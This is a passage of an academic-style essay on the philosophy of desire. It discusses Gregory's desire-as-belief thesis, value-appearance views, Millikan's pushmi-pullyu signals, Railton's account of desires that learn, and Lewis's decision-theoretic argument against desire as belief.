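Gregory's own proposal is more radical than the claim that some beliefs motivate. He holds that to want to do something *just is* to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning something that counts in favour of doing it. On this view, a woman who wants to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* believes she has a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. The reason need not be moral, and there may be stronger reasons not to read the book.

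The proposal that desires are beliefs about reasons would solve a long-standing puzzle in moral philosophy. Judgements about what one ought to do seem to be beliefs, and they seem able to motivate, yet Humeans hold that only desires can motivate. If the proposal is right, all three claims can be true. It also fits the way people decide what they want. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China will think about the sights, the food and the weather, and may stop wanting to go if she learns that the trip has nothing to recommend it.

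As with moral convictions, the two directions of fit concern different propositions. The woman takes it to be true that she has a reason to read *Foundation*, and she is disposed to make it true that she reads it. Gregory thinks that "desire" draws attention to her disposition, while "belief about a reason" draws attention to her sensitivity to evidence, much as people might have different names for one multi-purpose penknife.

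An obvious objection is that people often do what they think they have reason to do without wanting to. Gregory imagines Tabatha, who insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist and then tells a taxi driver, "I want to go to the dentist please." He suggests that she doesn't want the pain but does want to go, all things considered. In *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead*, he argues more generally that we sometimes deny that people have a desire even though we know they have it.

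A review in *Mind* of Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) gives a harder case. Kunal is exhausted and does not much want to help at a soup kitchen, but he goes because he thinks he has most reason to. He denies that a desire to go is his main motive, though not that he has one. Gregory can say that Kunal misdescribes himself, and a Humean would have to say much the same.

Desires that people disown create the opposite problem, because they seem to occur without the belief. Amy has been addicted to heroin for years and craves it, though she believes that she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that she may have only a weak desire for heroin, which motivates her far more than it should, or that she may be moved by a drive rather than a desire. He is most inclined to combine these explanations and add that she also wants to avoid withdrawal.

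The appeal to a drive fits badly with the Humean claim that only desires motivate, which Gregory wanted to keep. He could restrict that claim to purposeful action, but people with addictions also act purposefully. They borrow money, make plans and travel across town to get a drug, and philosophers normally explain such behaviour by beliefs and desires. A drive that represents no goal cannot explain why Amy goes to one address rather than another.

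The reviewer in *Mind* adapts Davidson's example of the can of paint to make a similar point. A man working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie. He feels drawn to drink it, though he knows it would taste awful and is sure he has no reason to. He does not seem to hold the contradictory belief that he does have a reason, since he seems no more confused than someone looking at a familiar optical illusion. He is not merely thirsty either, since the look of the paint attracts him. So if his state is a desire, it is not a belief about reasons.

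Animals and infants also seem to want things without having beliefs about reasons. Gregory sees two possible replies. A cat can want milk without knowing that milk comes from mammals, so perhaps it can also see an action as favoured in some way while understanding very little about reasons. Alternatively, cats and infants may have drives rather than the desires adults have. Gregory thinks the first reply may be right for chimpanzees and the second for salmon. In his book, he stresses how much better people are than animals at reasoning about means and ends, and holds that many animals have only something like desires.

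Both answers have a problem. If a cat can see an action as favoured, the belief in question may amount to little more than being drawn to the action, so it is no longer clear that Gregory has explained desire in terms of belief. If infants have only drives, a child who has been reaching for toys for months starts to want them only when she first grasps that there are reasons to do things, even though she may go on reaching in exactly the same way. Gregory also faces a formal objection from David Lewis and an empirical one, based on brain research, from Timothy Schroeder.

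### Desires as appearances of value

Dennis Stampe, Graham Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum have defended versions of a different account of desire, on which to want something is for it to *seem* good. On this view, a person can have a desire without endorsing it. Drinking the paint might seem good to the man at the vat although he knows it isn't, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to the lecturer who has measured them.

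Oddie adds an argument about how people form value judgements. As Lauria and Deonna summarise it, these judgements should have a source in experience, and that source cannot be another evaluative belief. Desires could be the source if they are appearances of value. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks people learn what is good from pleasure and pain, since these are experiences too.

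Oddie also shares Quinn's intuition that the man who turns on every radio he passes has no desire to do so. Joshua May notes that we might have to suppose the man dislikes silence to make sense of him. Holton recalls a similar character of Anscombe's, who says "I want a pin", is handed one, says the wish is gratified and puts the pin down.

These cases suggest that desire involves more than a disposition to act, but the missing element need not be an appearance of value. The man with the radios also gets no pleasure or satisfaction from turning them on. Sinhababu counts pleasure and directed attention among the normal effects of desire, so he could deny that the man has a desire without appealing to how good the action seems. The case is therefore a problem only for someone who thinks that desire is just a disposition to act.

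Gregory thinks desires respond to evidence in a way that appearances do not. He saw a trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* that made the film look thrilling, but reviewers and friends had told him it was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. The trailer for *The King's Speech* made that film look dull, but people told him it was excellent, and he wanted to see it. In both cases, his desire followed his belief rather than the appearance.

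An appearance theorist can reply that the filmgoer wanted a good evening at the cinema for its own sake, and that the reviews changed only an instrumental desire by telling him which film would provide it. In *Desire-as-Belief and Evidence Sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) goes further, arguing that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence, and that the appearance view explains the sensitivity they do have better than Gregory's view does. The case of the man at the vat supports this, since he is still drawn to the paint after he has all the evidence.

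Gregory also argues that appearances cannot make an action rational. If someone has the illusion that a floor slopes but believes that it is level, we judge what she does by her belief. But desires do seem to affect what it is rational to do. If two people would enjoy a milkshake equally but only one of them wants it, that person seems to have a reason to buy it that the other lacks.

The reviewer in *Mind* doubts that desires have this much authority. Someone might want a latte far more than he wants to spend the money on food for a homeless person, but the latte would not obviously be the rational choice. Perhaps desires only make actions intelligible. An appearance of value could do that by indicating a reason, even if the agent turns out not to have it.

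### Wanting what seems bad

The view that desires are beliefs about reasons and the view that they are appearances of value both imply that people want only what they see as favourable in some way. Stocker argued against this in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). One of his examples is a person who, in a fit of guilt, wants his own life to go worse. David Velleman later gave the example of Satan, who wants to do things because they are bad.

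Gregory denies that these are counterexamples, because Satan may think he has reasons to do bad things and the guilty person may think he has reasons to harm himself. An appearance theorist can say that something bad on the whole still seems good in one respect. Revenge might seem sweet, for instance, or suffering might seem to restore a balance. This kind of description suits Satan and the guilty person well enough, but it is less convincing for someone who kicks a stone along the pavement on a whim and would be puzzled to hear that kicking it had struck her as good.

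In their chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argue that a person can want something while judging it to be bad, being unsure of its value, or having no view about its value, and that none of this is possible if a desire is an evaluative belief. The view that desires are appearances of value avoids this difficulty but faces another. People often want something *because* they have judged it to be good, and it is hard to see how they could if desires were like perceptions, since nobody sees a stick as straight because she has judged it to be straight.

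Döring and Eker are right that both kinds of evaluative view have difficulty explaining some ordinary desires. But their conclusion does not establish what a desire is. If wanting requires no favourable view, they must either find another way to distinguish the person who kicks a stone on a whim from the man with the radios, or accept that the man wants to turn the radios on.

Federico Lauria defends a third view in the same collection, that to desire something is to represent it as what *ought to be*. "Ought" here applies to states of affairs and not just to actions, as in the thought that no child ought to go hungry. Lauria believes that this explains direction of fit better than goodness does. Many good things already exist, and seeing that they are good doesn't require anything to change, whereas thinking that something ought to be so when it isn't implies that the world should change.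 His view also places desire between evaluation and motivation, so someone can want a thing because she thinks it good, and then act because she wants it.

Stocker's guilty person fits this account well, since he may feel that he ought to suffer. Small desires fit it less well. Someone who fancies a second biscuit does not seem to think that something is wrong with the world because she hasn't eaten it. Lauria could reply that the "ought" is very weak and that the person need not believe it. But then it is hard to distinguish representing the biscuit as something she ought to have from simply wanting it.

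### Millikan: signals that describe and direct

Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) starts with simple animal signals, whereas the previous accounts all start with human desires and what they represent. Each of these signals is both *descriptive*, with the direction of fit of a belief, and *directive*, with that of a desire, so Millikan named them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

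Her account relies on *proper functions*. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is what past things of that type did that explains why the type continues to be reproduced. A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. The eyeblink reflex may be triggered uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, but keeping things out is still its function. This allows for misrepresentation, because a signal can fail to perform its function.

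A hen calls when she finds food, and her chicks run to her and eat. Millikan derives two contents from this:

- The function of the call is to bring the chicks to the food. It is therefore directive, with a content something like "come here now and eat".
- Coming to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food where she calls. The call is therefore also descriptive, with a content something like "here's food now".

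Millikan's example is a hen's food call, which both describes where food is and commands the chicks to go there. The description is false if there is no food, and the command fails if the chicks stay where they are. Millikan assumes that a chick runs to the food directly in response to the call, without first forming a belief about where the food is, recalling that it wants to eat, and inferring that it should go. She therefore denies that the call is a description and a command joined together, and regards it as more primitive than either.

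Millikan argues that a pure description is useless on its own. An animal that stores the fact that there is food behind the barn gains nothing from it until it combines that fact with a goal, and a pure goal is just as useless without facts. To benefit from either, the animal must already be able to make simple practical inferences, whereas a chick needs only to respond to the hen's call. Millikan adds that evolution often splits one structure with several uses into separate structures with one use each. She therefore expects separate beliefs and desires to have come later than states that both describe and motivate.

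This is a hypothesis about evolution, and whether a particular signal fits Millikan's description depends on what the animal does with it. She gives the honeybee's dance as another example, because it indicates both where nectar is and where to fly. But she notes that a bee ignores a dance that indicates nectar where the bee has previously found a large body of water. The bee evidently uses information about its surroundings for more than flying to places. Millikan can still say that a mark for nectar on the bee's inner map both describes and directs, provided the bee uses such marks only to fly to the nectar.

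Millikan thinks people still have some states of this kind. A person's intention to go to the dentist tomorrow guides her there, and she also relies on it when she plans the rest of the day. It would be wasteful for the brain to store the same thing twice, once as a goal and once as a prediction. Unlike the hen's call, the intention has the same content in both roles. Millikan suggests that unreflective thoughts about social norms are similar. When a parent tells a child, "We don't eat peas with our fingers," the parent is both describing what people do and telling the child what to do.

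Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have both kinds of content, the core of Millikan's theory implies that all representations do. A belief helps to produce behaviour, and a desire leads to successful action only under certain conditions, so each could seem to have both an effect and a condition. Millikan can answer that a belief has no fixed effect of the relevant kind. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet may help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned it. If this answer fails, a philosopher could still accept her description of the hen's call and look for a different theory of how representations get their content.

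Millikan's examples provide a plausible case of one state that both represents and motivates, in an animal that need not have any beliefs about reasons or value. Even if she is right about hens, it does not follow that human desires represent facts, and she classes those desires as purely directive.

### Two roles or two parts

A state can both represent and motivate without having separable parts. On Millikan's account, an intention has one content that plays two roles. The hen's call has two contents, but no part of it could still carry the information about food without the direction to come. For Gregory, too, the belief that one has a reason to do something is itself the state that disposes one to do it.

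In a compound state of the kind Railton proposes, by contrast, the evaluating part or the action-guiding part could presumably change alone if the connection between them failed. The woman who stops visiting her neighbour would then be an example, with her evaluation intact and her motivation gone. Smith's objection does not apply to this kind of state, because he argued only that a state without parts could not lose half of itself.

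But a belief that something is good, together with a desire for it, also has two parts, and no Humean denies that people have both. Anyone who proposes a two-part state therefore has to explain how the evaluation regulates the motivation, and show that this happens within the desire itself rather than through one state's effect on another.

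## Railton's proposal that belief and desire both guide action and learn

Railton proposes that the evaluation regulates the motivation through an expectation. A person who favours an outcome expects to benefit from it and works for it accordingly. Once she has it, her experience of it leads her to favour it more or less than before. He developed this account of desire in a 2012 address, "That Obscure Object, Desire", and presented it alongside a matching account of belief in a 2017 chapter of *The Nature of Desire*.

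### Learning what one wants

People speak of learning what they want, but the standard model makes it hard to say what they could be learning. The word "learn" usually implies a fact. If Railton texts a friend that he is back in town, the friend can learn this only if Railton really is back, however honest he is being. With a desire there seems to be no such fact to learn, since Railton's desire for water is neither false when he has none nor true when he gets some.

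People learn skills, such as riding a skateboard or using the French subjunctive, as well as facts. Railton thinks these skills also depend on internal models of the world, which can be more or less accurate. If desires can learn, they must also have some part that experience can show to be accurate or inaccurate.

Railton's main example is a law graduate who gets her dream job at a leading New York firm. She works hard and makes partner well ahead of schedule, but finds that she is not satisfied. She says, "I've learned that this isn't the life I want after all." Railton looks for an account on which her statement could be literally true.

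### The three definitions

Railton defines belief and desire as two instances of a more general kind of state, which he calls a sentiment. Each definition has three clauses. In paraphrase:

| | Belief that *p* | Desire that *p* | Any sentiment about *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward a representation of *p* | Some degree of confidence or trust | Some degree of favour | Some degree of feeling |
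| What the attitude regulates | How strongly the person expects things to be as *p* portrays them | How strongly she expects *p* to be satisfying or beneficial, and how motivated she is to bring *p* about or sustain it | An expectation about *p* that guides action and may motivate it |
| Correction by outcome | Confidence tends to rise if experience meets the expectation and fall if it does not | Favour tends to rise or fall if *p* turns out better or worse than expected | The feeling tends to change with how far, and in which direction, experience departs from the expectation |

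At the start of her career, the lawyer has a very favourable picture of being a partner, so she expects it to satisfy her and works long hours to become one. When partnership disappoints her, her picture of it becomes less favourable, so she expects less from it and makes less effort to keep it.

Railton illustrates belief with his watch, which is less reliable in the tropics than at home. When it shows noon there, he believes only weakly that it is noon, and he looks for confirmation before an important meeting. The content of his belief is definite and either true or false, but his trust in it is weak. That trust depends on how well the watch has kept time.

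Railton defines a belief that *p* as involving an expectation that *p* is so, and a desire that *p* as involving an expectation about what *p* would be like. The young lawyer's desire is therefore in error if partnership would be less satisfying than she expects, not just because she isn't a partner yet. Railton also holds that belief and desire can guide action only together, so he can accept the Humean claim that no belief moves anyone without a desire. But he rejects the further claim that a desire cannot be correct or mistaken.

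### A rule for correcting expectations

A simple rule shows how an outcome might correct a belief or a desire. It is only an illustration and is not Railton's own, since his definitions contain no numbers:

new value = old value + rate × (outcome − old value)

The rate, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap each experience closes. Suppose the lawyer expects partnership to be worth 10, and each month of it turns out to be worth 4. With a rate of 0.5, each month halves the gap, so her expectation falls to 7 after one month, 5.5 after two and 4.75 after three. With a rate of 0.1, it would still be about 8.4 after three months, so a strong desire could persist through a good deal of disappointment.

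The same rule can describe trust in a watch, if a correct reading counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, trust of 0.9 falls to 0.45 after one wrong reading, then rises to 0.725 after a correct one.

Railton calls a change of this kind "discrepancy-reduction". He argues that a system that acts on its expectations and corrects them in light of the results will tend to adapt to its surroundings. He adds that limited experience can be unrepresentative, and that what a learner can discover depends on the categories she can recognise. A lawyer who thought of jobs only in terms of pay and prestige might never find out that what she dislikes is working alone.

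### Hume on belief as a feeling

Railton takes the idea that belief is a sentiment from Hume, the philosopher people usually cite for the sharp contrast between belief and desire. Hume held that belief belongs to the feeling, or "sensitive", side of human nature more than to the thinking side. He reached this conclusion by asking how believing something differs from merely thinking of it:

- Truth does not make the difference. What people imagine or suppose can also be true or false.
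- An extra idea, such as the idea of existence, does not make it either. To think of God and to think of God as existing is to have the same idea.
- People can combine ideas as they please. If belief were an extra idea, they could therefore believe whatever they liked, which they cannot.
- Belief must therefore be a feeling, or a way of conceiving an idea that gives it influence over thought and action.

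Railton describes the feeling of belief as a calm assurance that stays in the background until someone loses it. Hume lost this assurance when sceptical arguments left him ready to "reject all belief and reasoning". He could not reason his way out because he no longer trusted his reasoning, but ordinary life restored his confidence.

If assurance need not feel like anything in particular, Hume's use of "feeling" means only that belief comes in degrees, does not obey the will, and governs what people do. A defender of the standard model can agree with this, since credences also come in degrees and help determine choices. Still, Railton's reading shows that the standard model should not treat belief as a passive record of facts.

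Hume's account of desire starts with pleasure and pain. A pleasure leaves behind an idea, and when that idea returns it produces a desire, which then spreads to whatever would help bring the pleasure about. On Railton's reading, the desire presents its object in a favourable light. He adapts Hume's argument about belief to argue that this does not consist in adding the thought that the object is good. If it did, we could make ourselves want to eat chalk just by supposing that eating it would be good.

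The argument shows that a desire is not a *supposition* that something is good, but a desire could still be a *belief* that something is good, because people cannot believe at will either. The argument therefore does not count against Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons. Railton has better evidence in Hume's observation that people will take a trivial advantage now over a much greater one later, even when they are "fully convinc'd" that the later one is better. Their desires then differ from their beliefs about value.

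Hume described this as a mistake in desire, writing that human nature "makes us desire objects more according to their situation than their intrinsic value". He also thought that people stop valuing good things once they are used to them. Railton infers that Hume recognised errors of desire that do not reduce to errors of belief. That reading is hard to reconcile with Hume's statement that a passion can be contrary to reason only when some "judgment or opinion" accompanies it. "Intrinsic value" could also mean only what a person would prefer if both goods were equally far off. Hume's support for the proposal is therefore uncertain.

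Railton does not say that desire aims at "the good", because things can excite, entice or engage people in many ways that have little to do with goodness. Someone can kick a stone on a whim without seeing anything good in it. But his definition of desire requires the person to expect some satisfaction or benefit, and Stocker's guilty man, who wants his own life to go worse, does not obviously expect either. Railton could say that the man expects relief, though this is hard to test if every wish for something bad counts as a wish for relief.

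### Why hunger is a poor model for desire

Desire may seem unable to learn partly because people think of it as a drive like hunger. Hunger can be out of proportion to the need for food, but people don't call it incorrect, because a drive need not represent anything. Railton accepts that if all desires were drives, it would be very hard to argue that they learn.

But if all desires were drives like hunger, it would also make no sense to say that the world has to fit a desire. The world can fit a state only if the state specifies how the world should be, and hunger does not. Relieving hunger changes the body but does not make the world match anything in the mind. A defender of the standard model therefore cannot use drives to show that desires have only this direction of fit.

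Aristotle had already distinguished appetite, which needs no object in mind, from the pursuit of a goal. His word for pursuing a goal, *boulesis*, is related to the name for a deliberative assembly. People can deliberate only about what they can represent, and a goal may be a state of affairs that has never existed, so the lawyer had to imagine being a partner before she could plan to become one.

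Someone might reply that hunger does have a goal, which is to remove the bodily need. Railton responds by citing the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who describes dogs that still wanted to eat when their stomachs had been filled through a tube and they had no deficit to remove. Railton concludes that the dogs wanted to eat because they represented eating favourably. The dogs' behaviour is evidence that removing a need is not what makes food rewarding, but it is weaker evidence for Railton's conclusion, because the smell of food might have set them eating without their representing eating as a goal.

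In *On Desire 2018. Part 52* (2018), a blogger complains that Railton protects his theory by leaving hunger, thirst, sex and pain out of desire. This is not quite fair, because Railton separates hunger from wanting to eat, and wanting to eat can satisfy his definition. Pain is harder for his theory to explain, because someone with her hand on a hot stove wants the pain to stop, and she does not seem to want this any less if past relief was a little disappointing.

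### How one desire can have two directions of fit

The favour in the lawyer's desire has to fit the world, because it is out of proportion if partnership isn't worth what she expects. Her motivation sets a goal that the world has to fit, which is that she become a partner. Smith argued that no state could have both directions of fit, because the perception that not-*p* would have to both remove the state and leave it in place. That does not happen here, because if the firm passes her over this year, she has no reason to think less of partnership, and she keeps trying. Her favour responds to what partnership is like, which she finds out only once she becomes a partner.

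The compound state can therefore go wrong in two ways. The lawyer may favour partnership more than it deserves, or her motivation may stop following her evaluation. Railton gives addiction as an example of the second, since people can crave a drug that no longer gives them any pleasure. Neuroscientists call this wanting without liking. In weakness of will, someone may think very favourably of an action and still make little effort to do it.

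Addiction causes a problem for his definition. *Railton, Peter – That Obscure Object, Desire* (2013), a summary of the 2012 address, suggests that he agreed with Quinn that the man who turns on every radio he passes has no desire to do so, because he has the disposition but is not attracted to what he does. By the same reasoning, a person with an addiction who no longer looks favourably on the drug does not desire it. Yet the notice for a lecture of Railton's, UMBC's *Philosophy Talk* (2017), describes addiction as "a regulative failure internal to desire". He could say that her craving is what remains of a desire that once included both attraction and disposition, whereas the man with the radios never had such a desire. But two people with the same urge and the same lack of attraction would then differ only in their histories.

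Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, also divides desire into an evaluating part, its valence, and an urge to act. He thinks that only the urge has the direction of fit that philosophers usually ascribe to desire, and that people mainly use the valence to decide what to do. The urge affects their decisions indirectly, because resisting it can be effortful and unpleasant. If he is right, the standard model explains decisions by the wrong part of desire, since the state that the world has to fit plays only a small role in them.

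Neither division proves that the two parts belong to one state. Favour normally regulates motivation, but separate states can regulate each other too. When people believe it is raining, they often want umbrellas, but nobody concludes that the belief is part of the desire. Railton has to show that favour is not just a belief about value that affects a desire.

### Whether all the learning is in belief

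Railton himself sets out how a defender of the standard model can explain the lawyer's disappointment in the same way as the miserable walk in the rain. The lawyer always wanted a satisfying life, and she has found out that partnership does not give her one. Decision theorists can say much the same: her credences change while her preferences stay fixed.

Railton's definitions make this explanation more tempting. A desire that *p* includes an expectation that *p* will be satisfying. If someone is confident that *p* will be satisfying, and her confidence rises and falls with experience, then she has what Railton calls a belief. So a desire, as he defines it, may include a belief. In the numerical example, the value that falls from 10 to 4.75 may only be the lawyer's estimate of how satisfying her job is.

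Railton can reply that people's favour and their estimates sometimes differ, as when someone takes an earlier good despite knowing that the later one is better. The lawyer may decide after one month that partnership is worth only 4. If her favour follows the rule with a rate of 0.5, it will be 7 then and 5.5 a month later. For a while, she will know that the job is a disappointment and still be drawn to it. Her belief has already reached the right value, so something else must be changing over the following months.

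People do seem to go through this, for instance with a charming friend who keeps letting them down. If so, not all the change is in belief, but many Humeans can accept that. Sinhababu denies only that reasoning from beliefs alone can produce a new desire, and allows experience to change desires in other ways. He need not agree that the lawyer's original desire was an error and that her disappointments corrected it.

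A Humean can also ask why each month counts as a 4. If the reason is that it only partly satisfies a desire she had all along, then that desire has not changed. Some philosophers hold that all preferences ultimately depend on a few native ones, such as those for enjoyment, security and esteem. Railton replies that adults have intrinsic desires they lacked as infants, and that people can come to want whatever they see in a sufficiently favourable light. He does not prove that these new desires are intrinsic. His opponents would say that an adult who thinks she has come to love chess for itself still wants it for the enjoyment or the esteem.

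### Whether the lawyer wanted partnership for itself

Richard Chappell raised a related doubt about an earlier draft of Railton's theory. Chappell (2009), in *Structures of Dynamic Desire*, considers someone who wants to try an exotic fruit and expects it to have a new and pleasant taste. He suspects that she really wants the taste, in which case her desire for the fruit is purely instrumental. To see whether Railton's account could apply more widely, he distinguishes five kinds of desire she might have:

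- *Instrumental*: she wants the taste, and any other source of it would do as well.
- *Purely ultimate*: she wants the fruit itself, and her desire does not depend on expecting anything further from it.
- *Conjunctive*: she wants to eat this fruit and for it to taste good. If it is bland, she has not got what she wanted.
- *Conditional*: she wants the fruit on condition that it tastes good. If it is bland, her desire is cancelled, and the question of whether she got what she wanted doesn't arise.
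- *Contingent*: she wants the fruit for its own sake, and she gets what she wanted even if it is bland. But as a matter of psychological fact, a bland fruit will make her stop wanting it.

Railton calls the lawyer's desire intrinsic and says that it was satisfied when she made partner and that disappointment weakened it. Of Chappell's five kinds of desire, only the contingent desire fits this description, and Chappell's best guess is that Railton has something like it in mind.

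Railton does not say how he knows that the lawyer's desire was intrinsic. One possible test is whether she would have given up partnership without regret for any other career that promised her the same satisfaction. If so, she wanted partnership only as a means. If she would have refused, her desire was not purely instrumental, though it might still have been conjunctive or conditional.

Even if her desire was intrinsic and contingent, it may not have *learned* anything. Chappell imagines someone who likes ice cream but gets a painful brain-freeze whenever she eats it. She comes to dislike ice cream for its own sake, and still dislikes it after learning how to avoid the pain. Experience has changed an intrinsic desire, and no belief about the pain now sustains the change. But this is more like conditioning than like finding out the truth about ice cream. *On Desire 2018. Part 53* (2018) has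 a similar example, in which a person who has been stung comes to want to avoid bees for its own sake. So to show that desires learn, Railton needs to show more than that they change when an outcome disappoints.

Chappell suggests that people's ultimate desires may regulate one another. The lawyer might want partnership, time with her friends and useful work, each for its own sake. If partnership leaves her no time for her friends, she may come to want it less, even though it was never a means to friendship. This is the most promising reading of Railton's view, because it explains her disappointment without assuming a master desire for satisfaction. It does not cover purely ultimate desires, if there are any. Someone who wants pleasure for its own sake cannot discover that pleasure is less pleasant than she expected. Chappell thinks that Railton might dismiss such desires as an invention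 of theorists, and the 2017 definition seems to exclude them.

### Whether a changed desire tracks value

Railton counts a change in desire as learning only if it responds to relevant evidence and the new valuation corresponds to a genuine value. In *On Desire 2018. Part 55* (2018), the same blogger argues that there are no such values for desires to match. Someone who gains weight has changed but has not discovered her true weight, and a new fear of bees may likewise be just a change. The blogger compares the lawyer to someone who sips from a cup that he thinks holds hot chocolate and tastes coffee. He wanted hot chocolate all along and has found out that the cup doesn't contain it, so he has not corrected his desire for what is in the cup.

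The comparison with the cup restates the view that all learning takes place in belief, but the doubt about value is separate. Railton answers that degrees of confidence are not true or false either. If someone is 70 per cent confident of rain and the day stays dry, her confidence was not false, but it could still be more or less appropriate to the evidence. Railton thinks the same applies to how strongly she favours something.

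This answer only partly succeeds. Someone who is often 70 per cent confident of rain can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of those days, and the weather does not depend on her attitudes. The lawyer can also check her expectation and learn from it, since it is a fact that partnership satisfies her less than she thought it would. But she learns only how satisfying partnership is *for her*, which falls short of what Hume called an object's "real and intrinsic merit".

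The blogger's account of trust may give Railton most of what he needs. The blogger agrees that a person can be too trusting, because trusting too easily puts her other desires at risk. How much she should trust people depends on what else she wants, not on any further "actual value". In the same way, the lawyer's desire for partnership could be too strong given her other ends. Railton could accept this and still call the change learning, though he could not then say that a person's desires were mistaken *as a whole*. On this view, a miser whose desires all suited one another would have nothing to learn. Railton probably wants to say more, since the University of Oxford's *(1/6) 2018 John Locke Lectures* (2018) describes lectures in which he used his account to defend realism about norms.

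The blogger also points out that desires fade. A hungry person wants food less as she eats, but she has not discovered that food is worth less than she thought. The blogger presents this as an objection to Railton's remarks on familiarity, but misreads them. Railton cites Hume on familiarity as a way in which desires go wrong, when people stop caring about things that are still good.

Familiarity is still a problem for Railton. Suppose partnership really is worth 10, but the lawyer has grown so used to it that each month feels like a 4. Under the rule, her favour will fall to 7, 5.5 and 4.75, exactly as it would if the job were poor. The third clause of his definition fits both cases, so it cannot distinguish a person who has learned that her job is dull from one who has become jaded. Railton needs an independent account of genuine value to make that distinction, and he did not give one in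 2017.

A good way of learning does not guarantee good results either. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues this about moral intuitions, which Railton has traced to sophisticated learning systems. Even if he is right about their origin, it argues, philosophers who appeal to their intuitions still have to give reasons for trusting them. The same could be true of desires.

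Railton gives examples of desires that go astray. An advertisement that shows a watch among attractive, confident people can make a viewer want one, and propaganda can turn groups against each other after years of living together in peace. He answers that acting on a false picture tends to bring disappointment, which gives people a chance to correct themselves. The watch's buyer may soon notice that nobody admires him for it. But people who have driven out their neighbours no longer meet them, so they lose the experience that might have changed their minds.

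### Desires that get no feedback

Some desires are for things that the person will never experience, such as a novelist's desire for her last book to appear after her death. Railton says he has mostly considered simple cases, in which experience of the outcome is directly relevant. He thinks people can also learn in more abstract or impersonal cases, provided they can detect, "even indirectly", a gap between what they imagined and what bringing about the outcome is really like.

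That condition covers many desires. A donor who pays for a well in a distant village can learn from letters that nobody uses it. Railton also follows Hume in thinking that people learn through sympathy, so the donor may want to build fewer wells after hearing how much trouble this one has caused. The novelist gets no such letters, but Railton might say that her desire is still *disposed* to weaken if publication disappoints her. Her desire would then fit his definition, but that would not mean she could learn whether publication was worth wanting. He also does not explain what would count as a disappointing outcome for someone who has died.

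She could change her mind beforehand by rereading the manuscript. McCormack discusses a similar case in which someone wants a coffee, remembers that it would be her third before noon, and infers that it would make her sick. She stops wanting it without taking a sip. McCormack explains that desires depend on how people already represent things, so evidence that changes the representation can change the desire. Railton can accept this, but such cases do not help him against the standard model, because a change in belief explains the change in desire.

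Aversions can prevent their own correction. Railton says that people become less averse to something when it turns out better than they feared, but the error-correction rule has no effect without an outcome to compare with the expectation. Someone who is afraid of dogs keeps away from them, so she has few chances to discover that most are friendly and could stay afraid all her life.

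## Formal results on desire, credence and changing preferences

One objection to Railton was that the lawyer's favour for partnership may just be a belief about how good partnership is. If so, the strength of her desire for it should rise and fall with her credence that it is good. Decision theory represents desire and credence numerically, and David Lewis used it to argue that no rational person could always keep the two equal. It also makes precise the claim that partnership changed only the lawyer's beliefs, not her basic preferences.

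### Jeffrey's measure of desire

Lewis worked with the decision theory in Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey measured how much a person wants a proposition to be true by its *desirability*, which is an average of the values she gives to the various ways it could be true. Each way counts in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, supposing that the proposition is true. If *A* could be true in just two ways, *S* and *T*, then

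V(*A*) = C(*S* given *A*) × V(*A* and *S*) + C(*T* given *A*) × V(*A* and *T*)

where V stands for desirability and C for credence. Suppose a woman has applied for a job abroad. She thinks that if she gets it, there is a 0.75 chance that she will make friends there, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 0.25 chance that she will be lonely, which would be worth 2. The desirability of getting the job is 7.5 + 0.5 = 8.

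The desirability of getting the job is still 8 if she has almost no chance of getting it, because the weights already suppose that she gets it. Van Rooy explains in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes* that desirability differs in this way from expected value, which rises as the proposition becomes more probable.

The averaging has to start from the values of fully specific possibilities, or possible worlds. These values are not themselves averages, because a possible world leaves nothing open for the agent to have credences about. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that on the standard picture a person's desire for a proposition this specific is independent of her beliefs. Her basic preferences are her preferences among possible worlds.

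### Lewis's theorem

In *Desire as Belief*, a 1988 paper whose title Gregory later reused for his book, Lewis defended the Humean thesis that we are "moved entirely by desire". His imagined opponent holds that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Lewis wrote *A*° ("A halo") for the proposition that *A* is good. With desirability measured from 0 to 1, the opponent's claim becomes V(*A*) = C(*A*°), where V is desirability and C is credence.

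His first proof against this equation was algebraic. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, report that he came to think it needlessly complicated and published a simpler one in 1996, which goes as follows:

1. Suppose that V(*A*) = C(*A*°) for every rational person, whatever her credences are.
2. Learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
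3. When a rational person learns *A*, her new credence in *A*° is her old credence in *A*° given *A*. By step 1, this is also the new desirability of *A*, and by step 2 it equals the old one. So C(*A*° given *A*) = C(*A*°).
4. *A* and *A*° must therefore be independent, and must stay independent whatever else she learns.
5. Some information makes them dependent, so the equation cannot always hold.

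To see the last step, let *A* be the proposition that the woman gets the job abroad. She gives it a credence of 0.5, gives the same credence to its being good for her to get the job, and treats the two as independent. A friend who knows the firm then tells her that it turns down only people whom the job would suit. It follows that either she will get the job or it would be good for her to get it. This rules out one of four possibilities, and the other three share its credence equally:

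| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the job, and it is good for her | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She gets the job, and it is not good for her | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get it, but it would be good for her | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get it, and it would not be good for her | 1/4 | 0 |
| *Credence that the job is good for her* | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| *The same credence, given that she gets it* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

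By the equation, she should now want the job to degree 2/3. If an offer arrives, her credence that the job is good for her will drop to 1/2, so her desire must drop too. But learning that she has the job was not supposed to change how much she wants it.

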